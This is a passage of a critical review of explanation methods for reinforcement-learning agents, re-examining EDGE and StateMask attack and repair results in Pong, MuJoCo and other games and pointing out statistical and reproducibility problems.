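Saliency had a different problem in Pong, where its predictor could not identify losses. It still ranked first among the baselines in the Pong attack, ahead of three methods with accurate predictors. A predictor that nearly always predicts a win should give almost arbitrary step scores, so this result suggests that the Pong attack hardly measures the quality of the baselines' explanations. The Deep State Identifier experiments raise the same doubt, because a Pong agent lost 54.88 points when the steps were chosen at random.

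A simple rule that uses no return predictor also did much better than the four baselines. In 2017, Yen-Chen Lin and colleagues proposed attacking an agent at the steps where it most strongly prefers one action, measured by the gap between the probabilities of its most and least likely actions. Guo and colleagues used this rule to choose which steps in Pong got random actions.

| Steps changed in Pong | Best of the four baselines | Action preference | EDGE |
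|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −13.20 | −50.34 | −61.87 |
| 20 | −23.20 | −61.33 | −64.00 |
| 30 | −30.33 | −62.33 | −65.47 |

EDGE's advantage over this rule is statistically significant only with 10 steps (p = 0.04). The rule needs the agent's action probabilities, which the other methods don't need, and it chooses the steps separately in each game. But anyone with those probabilities can get most of EDGE's effect in Pong without recording or training anything.

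### Why the repair results are doubtful

Guo and colleagues write that the repair results for saliency in Pong are all zero because no random action turned a lost episode into a win, which left the table of repairs empty. However, their own results are −1.13, −1.91 and −2.38 points for 10, 20 and 30 replays per lost episode.

If the table of repairs was empty, the agent's policy did not change, and the differences of 1 to 2 points are due only to chance in the test games. Chance differences would then be about as large as most of the repair effects in Pong, including RUDDER's gain of 1.89. If the table was not empty, the explanation in the text is wrong, and saliency's repairs made the agent play worse.

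More replays do not reliably help. In Pong, EDGE's gain rose from 2.75 points with 10 replays to 4.84 with 20, then fell to 0.80 with 30. RUDDER gained 1.89, 4.48 and 3.28 points, so it beat EDGE with 30 replays. The p-value for an advantage of EDGE at that setting is 0.96, so a test for an advantage of RUDDER would give 0.04. Guo and colleagues suggest that a larger table corrects more losses but also changes actions in games the agent would have won. The rationale net's repairs made the Pong agent worse at all three settings.

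The reported spreads for the MuJoCo repairs are between 0.04 and 0.50 points, which is smaller than expected from chance in sets of 500 games. For a runner with a 62% win rate, chance alone shifts the measured rate by about 2.2 points from one such set to the next, and the difference between two sets varies by about 3.1 points. Reducing the variation in that difference to 0.5 points would take roughly 19,000 games per set.

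A change in win rate over 500 games is a multiple of 0.2 percentage points, so an average of three runs must be a multiple of about 0.067. All 15 attack results with 30 steps fit, but none of the 10 MuJoCo repair results in the main table do. The repair tests must therefore have used a different number of games or a different calculation from the one in the paper.

The spreads are probably small because the games before and after the repair started from the same random seeds, so only games that matched the table could change. Reusing seeds is a sound way to reduce noise, unless the same seeds also produced the lost episodes used to build the table. In that case, the test would measure how well the agent replays corrected games instead of how well it plays new ones.

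The matching rule makes this possibility more serious. In games with continuous states, the agent uses the table only if the current state differs from a stored one by less than 0.0001 in total. Taken literally, this means an average difference below 0.0000003 per number for a MuJoCo state of 380 numbers. A state in a new game would almost never be that close to a stored one, particularly in Kick-And-Defend, where starting positions are random. Guo and colleagues got similar results with thresholds ten times larger and ten times smaller, as would be expected if nearly all the matches were exact repeats. They argue instead that one agent's games are similar enough for near-identical states to recur.

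Cheng and colleagues later tried the same repair method while testing StateMask. With EDGE's scores, the win rate changed by 0.00 points in both MuJoCo games, compared with gains of 2.91 and 1.21 in the original paper. With steps chosen by three other methods, the changes were 0.00 points in Kick-And-Defend and between 0.25 and 0.75 in You-Shall-Not-Pass. These results are consistent with the table rarely applying to new games, but they do not prove that the original test reused old ones.

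### EDGE in the StateMask experiments

Cheng and colleagues replaced the four baselines with EDGE and two value-based methods (the highest-value rule and LazyMDP). The next table shows how many points the win rate fell when the agent acted at random at the top 10% of steps.

| Game | EDGE | Highest value | LazyMDP | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 63.04 | 0.40 | 36.17 | 84.90 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 2.64 | 14.80 | 28.87 | 35.93 |
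| Kick-And-Defend | 10.46 | 24.57 | 28.33 | 28.37 |
| StarCraft II | 70.00 | 77.33 | 72.00 | 83.00 |
| Connect 4 | 33.33 | 26.30 | 22.57 | 35.37 |
| Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.30 | 8.07 | 4.40 | 17.24 |
| Breakthrough | 6.53 | 18.00 | 18.90 | 88.73 |
| DouDizhu | 0.25 | 18.60 | 25.20 | 29.94 |

StateMask did best in all eight games, and also in CartPole and Pendulum, where the researchers measured the loss of reward. EDGE came last in seven of the ten games and second in the other three.

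Some of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. In StarCraft II, the standard deviations are between 6 and 14 points, so three runs are not enough to rank the methods. In Kick-And-Defend, StateMask beats LazyMDP by only 0.04 points. In Breakthrough, StateMask's lead of 70 points is too large to be explained by variation between runs.

Here too, a method can look far better or worse at one share of steps than at another. In Pong, choosing the states with the highest values is useless at 10% of steps, but at 30% the agent loses 70.13 points, nearly as many as the 71.07 it loses with EDGE.

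Cheng and colleagues also repaired agents by restarting lost games at the critical steps and training the agent further from there, instead of using a table. With nearly optimal agents, StateMask's gains were at most 2.5 points in the six games where they measured a win rate. Weaker agents gained much more, but the gains often depended little on which steps were chosen. In Breakthrough, all four methods raised the win rate by between 65.8 and 69.0 points, so most of the gain probably came from the extra training. A control group given the same amount of training from the start of the game would have separated the effect of extra training from that of the choice of steps.

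### The same method with very different results

Both papers report attacks on Pong, You-Shall-Not-Pass and Kick-And-Defend, so we can check whether EDGE's results hold up. The original experiment used 20 steps out of 200, which is closest to the 10% setting in the StateMask experiments. The table shows how much the win rate fell with the steps EDGE selected.

| Game | Original, 20 steps | Original, 30 steps | Rerun, 10% | Rerun, 20% | Rerun, 30% |
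|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 64.00 | 65.47 | 63.04 | 65.73 | 71.07 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 29.33 | 35.13 | 2.64 | 6.87 | 11.68 |
| Kick-And-Defend | 33.40 | 43.47 | 10.46 | 28.51 | 37.25 |

The Pong results agree well, even though Cheng and colleagues trained their own Pong agent. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, the original effect is 11 times as large as the rerun's. The other three methods lowered the rerun agent's win rate by 51 to 62 points at the 20% setting, so that agent was not unusually robust.

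Episode length could explain part of the gap between the original results and the rerun's, but not all of it. The original experiment padded every episode to 200 steps, and 10% of a shorter episode is fewer than 20 steps. If a typical episode had 100 real steps, the fair comparison for the rerun's 10% setting would be the original attack with 10 steps, in which the agent lost 9.60 points. But the 30% setting would then correspond to 30 steps, where the agent lost 35.13 points in the original experiment and 11.68 in the rerun.

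The sign of the scores may matter more. Cheng and colleagues took the absolute value of EDGE's scores, so a strongly negative weight counts as important. Because EDGE's predictions of a win or a loss depend only on the difference between its two sets of weights, taking absolute values within one set could select steps quite different from those in the original attack.

An attacker in a live game can only count steps from the start, because nobody yet knows when the game will end. If the blanks came before the game in one experiment and after it in the other, the same position would refer to different moments. The agents may also have differed, because both groups downloaded their MuJoCo agents from the same collection, which contains several versions of some players. Retraining EDGE from new random weights could also have produced different scores.

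StateMask and the value-based methods also have an advantage when the attack is tested on new games. They score the current state, so the timing of the attack can depend on what happens in the game, while EDGE's constant weights give only a fixed list of time steps. The original attack favored EDGE over methods that score each episode separately, and this one may have favored methods that score each state. In both papers, the method the paper proposed did best.

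Unfamiliarity with the code probably doesn't explain the gap, since three of the researchers had worked on EDGE and the team used its published code. Someone could probably find the cause by running both versions of the attack on the same downloaded agent with the same trained EDGE model, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

### Copied numbers and partial reruns

No later study appears to have repeated the comparison of all four baselines. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* lists Pong results for all four but copies them from the EDGE paper, so its table adds no evidence about how the methods rank. The table also lists the agent's policy parameters as an input to attention, the rationale net and EDGE, although Guo and colleagues assumed that they had no access to the policy.

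Yu and colleagues compared AIRS with attention and three gradient methods on other tasks, such as driving and cryptocurrency mining, but not with RUDDER or the rationale net. In his survey, Saulières uses EDGE's explanation of a lost Pong game to illustrate how to find important time steps. The evidence on how well RUDDER, saliency, attention and rationale nets explain an agent's return thus comes largely from one set of 2021 experiments.

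### What people preferred

Guo and colleagues also ran a user study with 30 people, a third of whom had never heard of explanations for reinforcement learning. The study compared EDGE with Greydanus and colleagues' saliency maps of single actions, but did not include RUDDER, attention, the rationale net or the gradient scores for time steps.

In the first part, people watched two agents play You-Shall-Not-Pass and had to identify the well-trained one. The other agent had overfitted to one opponent. Of the 15 people who saw EDGE's explanations, 11 chose correctly, compared with 10 of the 15 who saw saliency maps. Seven people in the EDGE group and five in the saliency group both chose correctly and found the explanation helpful. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.456).

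In the second part, all 30 participants saw both kinds of explanation for the same episodes, and 21 found EDGE's more helpful for understanding why the agent had won or lost. The reported p-value of 0.008 is slightly wrong, because it is the probability of more than 21 votes for EDGE if everyone chose at random. The probability of 21 or more is 0.021, which is still statistically significant. The preference is not surprising, though, because saliency maps of single actions do not show which moments decided a game.

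Cheng and colleagues asked 41 people to watch videos of Kick-And-Defend with the critical steps marked by StateMask, EDGE and the two value-based methods. StateMask was the favorite of 71% when the agent was nearly optimal and of 59% when the agent was weaker. Random choices among the four methods would give each about 25%.

The participants chose the explanation that best matched their intuition, which can be wrong about what decided a game. A viewer might reasonably pick the moment the ball flies into the goal, but by then the kicker can no longer change the result.
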